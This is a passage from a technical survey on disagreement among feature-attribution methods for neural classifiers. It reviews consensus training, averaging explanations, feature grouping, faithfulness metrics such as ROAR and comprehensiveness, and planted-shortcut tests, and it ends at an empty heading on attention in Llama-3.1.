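Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, made agreement itself a training objective. For each training example, they computed two explanations, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and rewarded the network when these correlated. With $s$ for Spearman's correlation and $p$ for Pearson's, the loss is

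$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\lambda$ sets the weight on consensus, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations. (The published formula has a plus sign where this one has a minus, but minimizing it would reward disagreement.) The researchers mostly set $\mu$ to 0.75. Their version of Spearman's correlation ranks scores by absolute size, so most of the reward does not depend on whether the two explanations agree on a feature's sign.

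They used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two explanations because ordinary training requires a differentiable loss. Exact ranks change in jumps, so they used a smooth approximation instead. The models were small networks for three tabular datasets with six or seven features each.

On new examples from the California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the share rose from 56% to 79%, equivalent to a rise in Kendall's tau from 0.12 to 0.58.

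The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for different weights on consensus. Schwarzschild and colleagues use a linear model's accuracy as the lower limit, since anyone willing to accept that accuracy could use the linear model instead, which is simpler to explain.

| Dataset | Linear model | Network, $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
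| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy fell by a negligible amount on the bank data and by 1.2 points on the electricity data. On the housing data it fell by 1.7 points, about half of the network's advantage over the linear model. Rewarding only Pearson's correlation at the same $\lambda$ reduced accuracy on the housing data to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

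Consensus training made the networks closer to linear, as the researchers had expected. A model whose gradient at the input equals its average gradient along the path from the reference may well have the same gradient all along the path. But when the researchers made networks more linear with weight decay instead, agreement hardly improved. Linearity alone cannot remove every disagreement, because even in a perfectly linear model, sensitivity and contribution can rank the inputs differently.

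Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the explanations had become worse. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, which have no predictive value, and counted how often an explanation's top five features included at least one of them. A random ranking would do so more than 98% of the time.

| Dataset | Consensus weight | LIME | SHAP | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
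|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 0 | 30.4% | 17.1% | 1.1% | 43.2% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Bank Marketing | 0.5 | 25.1% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 34.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| California Housing | 0 | 22.6% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| California Housing | 0.5 | 21.2% | 20.4% | 1.4% | 25.9% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Electricity | 0 | 11.8% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 15.8% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| Electricity | 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

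The study concluded that consensus training does not corrupt the explanations. The results on two datasets support this conclusion, since no method did worse. On the housing data, however, five of the six methods did worse, and SHAP included a random feature more than twice as often as before.

The test is also lenient, because it detects explanations that are no better than noise but not those that rank the useful features in the wrong order. A network can also learn by chance to rely slightly on a random feature, in which case a faithful explanation should give that feature some importance.

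The researchers describe agreement as a practical sanity check on explanations, but acknowledge that it does not in itself make a model more interpretable. Training for agreement weakens this check, because the loss rewards agreement equally whether the two methods are both accurate or make the same mistakes.

### Averaging several explanations

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and combines the explanations into one. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) describes AGREE, a method that averages the explanations and gives more weight to robust ones. To measure robustness, AGREE changes the input step by step toward another example of the same class that lies near the boundary with a different class. An explanation gets a high weight if it and the input change at similar rates along the way.

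Averaging can help if all the methods estimate the same true scores and make independent errors. If each of $M$ methods has a correlation of $r$ with the truth, their average has a correlation of

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/M}}.$$

If five methods each had a correlation of 0.6 with the true attributions and their errors were uncorrelated, their average would have a correlation of 0.86. If their errors correlated with one another at 0.5, the average would reach only 0.70.

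Averaging makes less sense for methods that measure different quantities. In the earlier review with "dreadful", "awful" and "slow", the leave-one-out scores are 0.1, 0 and 0.3, and the Shapley values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.3, which rank "slow" second, although leave-one-out ranks it first and Shapley values rank it last. The average for "dreadful" is neither the effect of deleting the word nor its Shapley share of the total, so someone who wanted either number would be better off with the original method.

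Pirie evaluated faithfulness with infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in output when the input changes. The plain mean and the robustness-weighted average performed best, ahead of the median and the single most robust explanation. The weights mattered little when the methods were about equally robust.

The mean explanation does well partly because of how infidelity is measured. Infidelity is usually defined as an average squared error, and the squared error of an average explanation can never exceed the average squared error of the explanations that go into it. This does not guarantee that the mean will beat the best single method, which is a harder test.

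Robustness is also a questionable basis for the weights. A method that returned the input's own values as its scores, without using the model at all, would look highly robust because its scores would change only as much as the input did.

### Scoring groups of features

Laberge and Ahmad, who proved that disagreements come from interactions between groups of features, proposed to reduce disagreement by choosing the groups so that most interactions fall within a group instead of between groups. For the three-word review, that means treating "dreadful" and "awful" as one unit. Adding both words raises the score by $1.1 + 1 - 1 = 1.1$, with or without "slow", and "slow" adds 0.3 with or without the pair. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value therefore both give 1.1 to the pair and 0.3 to "slow", which sum to the total of 1.4.

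The same step resolves the earlier entailment example, in which "asleep" and "awake" signaled a contradiction only together. As a group, the two words score 1 under both methods and outrank the unrelated word, which scores 0.6.

Here, higher agreement does come with better faithfulness, at least in theory, because Laberge and Ahmad's proof also covers faithfulness metrics. In practice, some interactions between groups usually remain. Laberge and Ahmad report that grouping reduced disagreements on tables and images, but they did not test it on text.

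Grouping loses detail, since a group's score doesn't show how much each member contributed. Putting the whole text in one group would remove all disagreement but explain nothing. Whether a coarser explanation is good enough depends on the question. In Laberge and Ahmad's presentation slides, for example, the question is whether an image classifier relies on background such as a fence and branches. Scores for the animal and its background would answer that without a score for each pixel.

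An earlier proposal by Laberge and others, which Pirie also discusses, divides the data instead of the features. It splits the examples into regions where the model has few interactions and explains each region separately. Among reviews that contain "awful", the three-word model simplifies to $1 + 0.1a + 0.3c$. If the reference also contains "awful", all four methods agree that "dreadful" adds 0.1 and "slow" adds 0.3. The split removes the disagreement by determining which comparison the explanation makes.

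### Treating disagreement as information

Some researchers build tools for inspecting disagreements instead of trying to reduce them. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that displays two versions of SHAP and LIME next to decision rules from the same random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Users look for conflicts and compare them with what they know about the subject. Three specialists tried it on weather data and found that it helped them spot influential features and avoid trusting predictions too readily, though the one without a background in explainable AI had trouble relating the rules to the scores.

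Some conflicts on the screen are uninformative. XALIGN shows how many rules mention a range of values for a feature, and a range can appear in many rules that apply to few examples. A high rule count next to a score near zero may therefore reflect only how XALIGN counts rules. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues judged agreement by eye and did not measure whether users understood the model better.

Silva's *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* (2025) describes Visagreement, a tool that plots a model's predictions so that users can find those on which attribution methods agree most and least. Silva and collaborators used it in case studies covering seven tabular datasets. In one case study, they tested whether agreement goes with better explanations, as measured by two quality metrics, and found no correlation. In another, they looked for particular features that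 caused disagreements and found no consistent pattern.

One study found that methods often disagreed most on examples where the model performed much worse. A follow-up study on two education datasets found a strong correlation between disagreement and model performance. These results suggest that disagreement could serve as a warning that a prediction is unreliable.

Disagreement may not work as a warning on text. In Jukić and colleagues' experiments, methods agreed slightly better on texts that the model never classified correctly during training than on texts that it always classified correctly. The average Pearson correlations were 0.40 for the never-correct texts and 0.28 for the always-correct texts on SUBJ, 0.30 and 0.24 on SST, and about equal on TREC and IMDB. Anyone using disagreement as a warning would first have to check, on labeled examples, whether it is higher or lower when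 their own model is wrong.

Silva's finding that agreement did not correlate with quality is the most direct evidence against judging explanations by agreement, but it depends on how well the two metrics measure quality. A metric that measures faithfulness poorly could miss a real relationship between agreement and quality. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares faithfulness metrics for individual explanations on tabular data and finds that the metrics also disagree with each other.

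## Diagnostic comparisons of explanation methods

Researchers can measure how each explanation method behaves on a trained model instead of comparing the methods with one another. Neely and colleagues recommended this in 2021 and pointed to five properties from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020).

The study used three datasets: e-SNLI, a version of SNLI; movie reviews averaging 835 tokens; and tweets labeled positive, negative or neutral. In all three, people had marked the words that justify the label. The models were an LSTM, BERT and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short runs of neighboring words. For each combination of model and dataset, Atanasova and colleagues trained five copies from different random seeds and kept five untrained copies for comparison.

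"A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification" compared six attribution methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass), LIME, Shapley values estimated by sampling, and occlusion, a form of leave-one-out that replaces a token with a filler value. Random scores served as a baseline. The study didn't include attention, so it doesn't show whether attention does better or worse than these methods.

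### Five properties

Agreement with human rationales measures how high a method ranks the words people marked. For each marked word, one calculates the share of words in the ranking, up to and including that word, that are marked. The average of these shares is the average precision. If people marked two words and a method ranks them first and third, its average precision is $(1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that a high value does not mean the scores explain the prediction, so the measure tests plausibility. Its chance level also varies a lot between datasets. Random scores get 0.57 on the tweets, where people marked about half the words, and 0.08 on the reviews, where they marked about 7%.

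Confidence indication tests whether attribution scores reveal how confident the model was. Most attribution methods can score a word for every class, not just the predicted one. The researchers used logistic regression to predict the model's confidence from the difference between the scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes, and recorded the average error. BERT's confidence is too easy to predict because it is nearly always high, so they also ran a version that repeated the rarer low-confidence training examples.

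A deletion test measured faithfulness by masking from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with those that had the highest attribution scores, and recording the model's F1 score at each step. The faithfulness measure is the area under the resulting curve. A small area means that F1 fell quickly, as it should if the top-ranked tokens mattered most.

The last two properties are consistency across models and consistency across instances. If two copies of a model process a text in similar ways, a good method should explain their predictions similarly. For each text, the researchers measured the distance between the two copies' internal activations and the distance between their attribution scores, then computed the Spearman correlation between these distances. The test across instances does the same for pairs of texts in a single model. Both tests assume that similar activations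 indicate similar reasoning, which is plausible but hard to check. For the CNN on movie reviews, even random scores had a consistency of 0.43 across models, higher than one of the two versions of gradient times input.

### Results and the effect of averaging

The table gives the mean of the five properties, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for some of the methods.

| Method | BERT, e-SNLI | BERT, reviews | BERT, tweets | LSTM, e-SNLI | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, tweets |
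|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
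| Gradient times input, averaged | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

A gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and LIME came first in two. But human agreement counts for a fifth of the mean score, so the rankings partly reflect plausibility. The means also don't show how poorly the methods did on long texts. In the deletion test for BERT on movie reviews, where a lower area is better, the best method scored 49.1 and random scores had 49.3. Occlusion scored 69.0, so masking the words it ranked highest reduced performance less than masking words at random.

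The last two rows of the table use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine the numbers for each token. Gradient times input gives one product for each dimension of a token's embedding. Suppose these products are 3 and −3 for one word and 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Averaging them gives 0 and 0.5, which ranks the second word higher. Taking the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, gives about 4.2 and 0.7, which ranks the first word higher.

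In the deletion test for BERT on e-SNLI, the L2 version had an area of 37.1, while the averaged version had 57.0, slightly worse than the 56.1 for random scores. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging many values smooths out the differences between words. Cancellation between positive and negative products probably contributes too. Choosing between L2 and averaging barely affected the plain gradient, which would make sense if the software took absolute values first, as common implementations do.

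Averaging the products ranks words exactly as their sum does, and in 2019 Jain and Wallace compared attention with the absolute value of that sum. On the LSTM for e-SNLI, the averaged version had an area of 49.5 in the deletion test, and the L2 version had 38.0. Jain and Wallace may therefore have judged attention against one of the weaker ways to turn gradients into scores, although the absolute value makes the match inexact.

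Much of the ranking reversed on confidence indication. With the rarer low-confidence examples repeated, Shapley sampling had an average error of 0.16 for BERT on e-SNLI, compared with 0.24 to 0.27 for the gradient-based methods and 0.28 for random scores. LIME also did well. Atanasova and colleagues had expected both results because Shapley sampling and LIME compute their scores from changes in the model's confidence. The averaged gradient times input, which did very badly in the deletion test, had the lowest error for the CNN on reviews and tweets. Unlike the L2 norm, it keeps the signs that show whether a word counts for or against a class.

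### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many other studies use two related deletion tests that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Let $R$ be the highest-ranked tokens in a text $x$, and let $p$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone}).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction depended on the chosen tokens, and low sufficiency, meaning that those tokens are enough to support the prediction.

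Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can conflict even in the review with "dreadful", "awful" and "slow", where leave-one-out ranks "slow" first and the Shapley value ranks it last. The table uses the model's score instead of a probability.

| Method and chosen words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, "slow" | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Shapley value, "dreadful" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out, "slow" and "dreadful" | 0.4 | 0 |
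| Shapley value, "dreadful" and "awful" | 1.1 | 0.3 |

When the tests use only each method's top-ranked word, leave-one-out scores better on comprehensiveness and the Shapley value scores better on sufficiency. When they use the top two words, both results reverse, even though the model and the two rankings are the same.

The example also shows how a deletion test can favor methods that also work by deleting tokens. When $R$ is a single token, comprehensiveness is that token's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out ranks the token with the largest score first, so no other method can score higher than it for a single token, as long as leave-one-out and the test replace missing tokens in the same way.

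Leave-one-out can lower the score most at the first removal and still do worse over the whole test, because it puts redundant words last. Removing the three words in leave-one-out order lowers the score from 1.4 to 1.1, 1.0 and 0. Removing them in Shapley order lowers it to 1.3, 0.3 and 0, which gives a smaller area under the curve and so a better result. Redundancy may also partly explain why occlusion did so poorly on the movie reviews, though the study did not examine this.

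### Masked texts unlike the training data

Masking can also change a model's output just because the masked input is unlike the training data. Most classifiers learn from complete sentences, but a deletion test masks up to 100% of the words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a given set of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Methods that compare the text with a reference input of a kind the model was not trained on fail the second condition, even when their scores predict the effects perfectly.

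One remedy, proposed in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), is to mask some tokens during fine-tuning so that the masked inputs in the later test resemble those the model was trained on. The procedure also checks at each step whether the masked text still resembles the training data. The paper argues that occlusion scores are valid only for models fine-tuned this way. If so, the leave-one-out scores in most of the earlier comparisons are suspect, including those used as a standard for judging attention. But the masking has to be done during fine-tuning, so the remedy does not help explain an existing classifier.

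### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to train a new model on the masked texts. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for images in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the part of every input that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. If the method found the important parts, the first model should be less accurate. Neely and colleagues cite the study's finding that gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings.

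ROAR can give a faithful explanation a poor score when the input contains redundant evidence. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "liked", and the model relies only on "great". A faithful method ranks "great" first, but a model retrained without that word can learn to use "liked" and perform just as well.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by recomputing the scores after every round. Its procedure, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model, computes that model's attribution scores, masks another 10%, and so on. In the example, "liked" would rank highest in the second round and be masked too. On an artificial problem with four redundant features, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

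Madsen and colleagues summarize the result as a percentage. At each masking level, let $b$ be the performance after random masking, $p$ the performance after masking by score, and $b_{\text{all}}$ the performance with everything masked. The percentage is the area between the curves for $b$ and $p$, divided by the area between those for $b$ and $b_{\text{all}}$. If the three values at some level are 90, 70 and 50, the method has produced $(90-70)/(90-50)$, or half, of the possible drop below random masking at that level. Random rankings get 0% on average, and negative values are worse than random.

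They included attention and used the LSTM architecture and datasets of Jain and Wallace, so their results bear directly on the original dispute.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
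| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| bAbI, task 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention has the highest value on five of the eight datasets. Several of these leads are within the margin of error, but the one on SNLI is not. On SST, attention is clearly worse than Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Gradient times input is the same as Jain and Wallace's gradient measure except for the absolute value. It did worse than random masking on SNLI, so failing to match it would be a strange reason to reject attention on that dataset.

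Some of attention's lead may come from a leak that Madsen and colleagues describe. They computed the gradient scores for the correct label, so a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. The word then signals a positive review, which the new model can learn to use. This leak makes a method look less faithful than it is. Attention weights are not specific to a label, so they probably leak less than signed gradient scores.

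A more basic limitation is that Recursive ROAR trains a new model at every step, so it evaluates a method on an architecture and a dataset, not on one trained model. Rankings score well if they identify words that carry information about the label. A ranking copied from a simple word-counting classifier might therefore do well, although it would contain no information about the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with copied attention weights had already suggested that attention identifies informative words. Serrano and Smith's finding that gradients did better than attention is compatible with the Recursive ROAR results, because they tested which hidden states a fixed model needed for its decision.

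Madsen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, but left attention out of the explanation methods because there is no single accepted way to combine the model's many attention heads. Integrated Gradients was the best method on SNLI, at 56.7, but worse than random on the third bAbI task, at −27.9. They concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so no general recommendation is possible. For both architectures, the largest drop in performance usually came within the first 10% or 20% of tokens. They inferred that the rankings become noisy among less important words, which is also a problem for any correlation over all the tokens.

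### Disagreement among the tests

Different faithfulness tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give an example that compares LIME, leave-one-out, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on a CNN, using a favorable SST sentence about a police film. Sufficiency ranked leave-one-out best and LIME worst, but a test that counts how many top tokens must be removed to change the predicted class ranked LIME best and leave-one-out worst.

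To decide which tests of faithfulness to trust, Chan and colleagues compared six of them by diagnosticity, which is how often a test rates an attribution method's scores above random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best, and tests based on a change in the predicted class did worst. But diagnosticity assumes that the attribution methods are usually more faithful than random scores, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. Chan and colleagues admit that a guaranteed answer would require a settled measure of faithfulness. And a test that reliably rates random scores lower may still be unable to tell a good method from a mediocre one.

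The disagreement is at least as clear for images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a CNN to recognize objects in small photographs. They scored the pixels with four attribution methods and, as a baseline, an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. They then applied two deletion tests. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input and SHAP performed best. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, which should leave the output nearly unchanged if the method is good, the edge detector was among the best and gradient times input was last.

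Tomsett and colleagues traced part of this reversal to the replacement color. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform color, and replacing them with an average color removes little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge with that average color changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible. Random colors destroy edges better, and switching to them changed which method scored best on the first test.

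They also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order across images. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance-level agreement, was at most 0.48, and at most 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below about 0.65 as unreliable. Low values could mean the test is noisy, or that different methods really are best for different images. In either case, the method that scores best over a whole dataset may be a poor choice for explaining one prediction.

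Their third test, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018 as "faithfulness", changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's score. This is a correlation with leave-one-out, which was half of what Jain and Wallace did with attention, except that they used Kendall's tau instead of Pearson's $r$. Faithfulness is therefore a version of the correlation test, although it is established as an alternative to it. Across the five sets of scores, the correlation between faithfulness and the first deletion test was only 0.00 to 0.34.

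*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares three metrics for tabular data. The first is an ablation test that perturbs features in order of their scores, and the second perturbs only the top $k$ features. The third measures how close an explanation method's output is to that of all the other methods, so it again uses agreement to evaluate explanations. The paper notes that if most of the candidate methods are poor, this metric will probably select a poor one.

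The researchers first took correct explanations of a logistic regression model and shuffled a growing share of them between examples, so that faithfulness had to fall. Only the ablation test's score fell steadily. On four real datasets, the metrics agreed little with each other. In one case, the top-$k$ test gave the best score to one reference input for Integrated Gradients when $k$ was at most 11, a different one from 12 to 41, and a third above that. With one type of perturbation, it ranked random scores above one of the real explanations.

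More recent work finds similar conflicts for explanations that language models write in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two faithfulness metrics to explanations from four models on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. Each metric either passes or fails an explanation, and on average they gave opposite results in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. Most of the conflicts went in the same direction, with one metric passing explanations that the other failed.

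### Choosing a test

Because of these conflicts, anyone who wants to know which method is the most faithful overall faces disagreement among metrics as well as among methods. The choice of metric can determine which method ranks first, much as the choice of gradients as the standard helped determine the verdict on attention. Averaging several metrics, as Atanasova and colleagues do in their overall scores, still requires choosing how much weight to give each one.

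Still, these tests have an advantage over correlating two attribution methods, because they measure the model's behavior and not just how similar the methods are. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when certain words are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of it remains when only those words are kept. The two scores can differ without either being wrong, though the problem of unfamiliar inputs affects both.

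*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. It attributes this to explanations whose meaning is left unspecified. A list of important words, for example, could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it. On this view, evaluators should choose a test based on what the user will take the explanation to mean.

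The paper applies this to loan denials. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant's profile. Suppose an applicant's credit history has two overlapping problems, each enough for a denial. Leave-one-out then scores both near zero, while the Shapley value credits both. The rules forbid omitting a principal reason, which favors the Shapley value here. But the notice is also meant to help applicants improve their applications, and an applicant could not tell from two Shapley values that fixing only one problem would not help. The paper concludes that the legal setting justifies some of the choices in the bank's procedure but leaves others open.

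## Tests with known answers and comparisons on current language models

Faithfulness tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which tokens a trained model relied on. Researchers can solve this problem for a few tokens by planting a shortcut. They train a model to rely on an artificial token, then check whether each attribution method ranks that token first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a protocol for text classifiers and applies it to the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME, but not to attention. On newer language models, the evidence about attention comes mostly from masking tests, which have no known answer.

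### Planting a shortcut

In the simplest version, researchers add two new tokens to the vocabulary, #0 and #1. They copy some movie reviews, insert one of the tokens at a random place in each copy, and label the copy 0 or 1 to match the token, regardless of whether the review was positive. They then add the copies to the original dataset, making it 20% larger, and train the model on the combined data.

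Bastings and colleagues also used two shortcuts that require a pair of tokens. With the "token in context" shortcut, #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third special token is also present. With the "ordered pair" shortcut, both #0 and #1 are present, and the one that comes first determines the label. To keep the model from reacting to just one special token, they inserted single special tokens into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged.

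A model trained on data containing a shortcut may not use it, so the protocol includes a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut and the shortcut determines the label. A model that learned the shortcut should get almost all of these texts right, and a model trained without it should do no better than chance. Three datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity) and three shortcuts gave nine test sets. The average accuracy was 99.95% for the LSTM and 99.91% for BERT, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Learning the shortcuts lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

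The labels in these test sets depend only on the planted tokens, so nearly any definition of importance should rank those tokens first. Even when the prediction needs two planted tokens together, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both rank them above words that contribute nothing. The correct answer therefore does not depend on how a method divides credit for interactions. A rank correlation between two methods measures only how much they agree, without comparing either to a correct answer.

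Bastings and colleagues scored each method by precision, the share of its top $k$ tokens that are planted, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens. If there are two planted tokens and a method ranks them first and fifth, its precision is 0.5. They also recorded how many of the top-ranked tokens are needed to include all the planted ones, which is five in this example.

### The best method depends on the shortcut

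The table gives precision on SST-2. In the "unknown or mask token" row, the reference input for Integrated Gradients is the unknown-word token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
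| Gradient, averaged | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown or mask token | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding token | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

On the LSTM, Integrated Gradients did best with the token in context, and gradient times input did best with the ordered pair. On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found nearly every planted token for all three types of shortcut, but on the LSTM it typically found only one token of each pair. A method that was perfect on one shortcut could do poorly on another. On the longer IMDB reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for the LSTM's single token but 0.35 for its token in context.

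How a method was configured mattered as much as which method was used. The first two rows of the table use the same gradients, but averaging lets positive and negative values cancel. Atanasova and colleagues had seen this problem only with gradient times input. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used averaged scores and found a single planted token in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues blame the averaging.

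Integrated Gradients depended most on its reference input. On BERT and IMDB, it found the single planted token 99% of the time with the mask token as the reference and 28% of the time with the padding token. Its precision for the ordered pair on SST-2 was 0.14, barely above the roughly 0.1 that random rankings would achieve on such short texts. Neely and colleagues used the padding token on DistilBERT, so some of the disagreement they measured may come from a poor reference. Their 1,000 samples for LIME look adequate, because LIME's precision for the ordered pair in IMDB on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000.

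Gradient times input may perform poorly on BERT because BERT normalizes the length of each embedding as soon as it enters the network. Making an embedding slightly longer or shorter therefore changes little, and that is the change whose effect gradient times input estimates. The same normalization would make Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference rank tokens much as gradient times input does. On BERT, the two methods had identical precision in all nine tests.

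All these results come from one trained copy of each model, so small differences between methods mean little. The gap between 0.14 and 1.00 is much too large to come from variation between trained copies.

### Limits of planted tokens

A planted shortcut determines only the top of the ranking. In a 20-token text with one planted token, the known answer fixes the order of only 19 of the 190 pairs of tokens, so two methods can both pass the test even if their rankings correlate very weakly. The test cannot show which method orders the remaining tokens better.

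Planted shortcuts are also unusually simple, since one or two tokens determine the prediction. In a real review, many words may support the same prediction, and a method that can find one decisive token may still do poorly when the evidence is redundant or spread out.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did include attention in a test with a known answer. They also planted artificial features, but first made the original content less useful by keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. Any model that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most

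$$\max(r,\; 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.7$, a model that reliably exceeds 70% accuracy must be using the planted feature. With $r = 0.5$, nothing else in the input predicts the label.

Zhou and colleagues also allowed for a model that relies on the absence of a feature. Suppose one class of images has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A model could recognize the second class by the absence of a watermark at the top, so a faithful explanation might highlight that empty area. They therefore counted attribution to either the top or the bottom area as correct.

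Researchers tested gradient methods, LIME and SHAP on image classifiers. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in the correct area, but that area covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would have placed 40% there. They tested attention separately, on text, and reported that it had deficiencies too. Because the kinds of model were different, the results do not show whether attention is better or worse than the other methods.

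Researchers can rank all of a model's parts by intervening on them directly, once they have chosen what counts as an effect. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) used activation patching, which involves overwriting the output of one part of the network and measuring how the prediction changes. They tested the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the scores from their own attribution method was 0.39 over all the heads, about 900 of which had almost no effect, and 0.905 over the heads that had a real effect.

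This is good evidence that items with almost no effect can lower a rank correlation, and Jain and Wallace had conceded that this might happen with words. But the two figures may exaggerate the contrast. Some effective heads raise the output and others lower it, and both methods agreed on the direction every time. That agreement alone produces a substantial correlation.

### Attention and gradients on Llama-3.1

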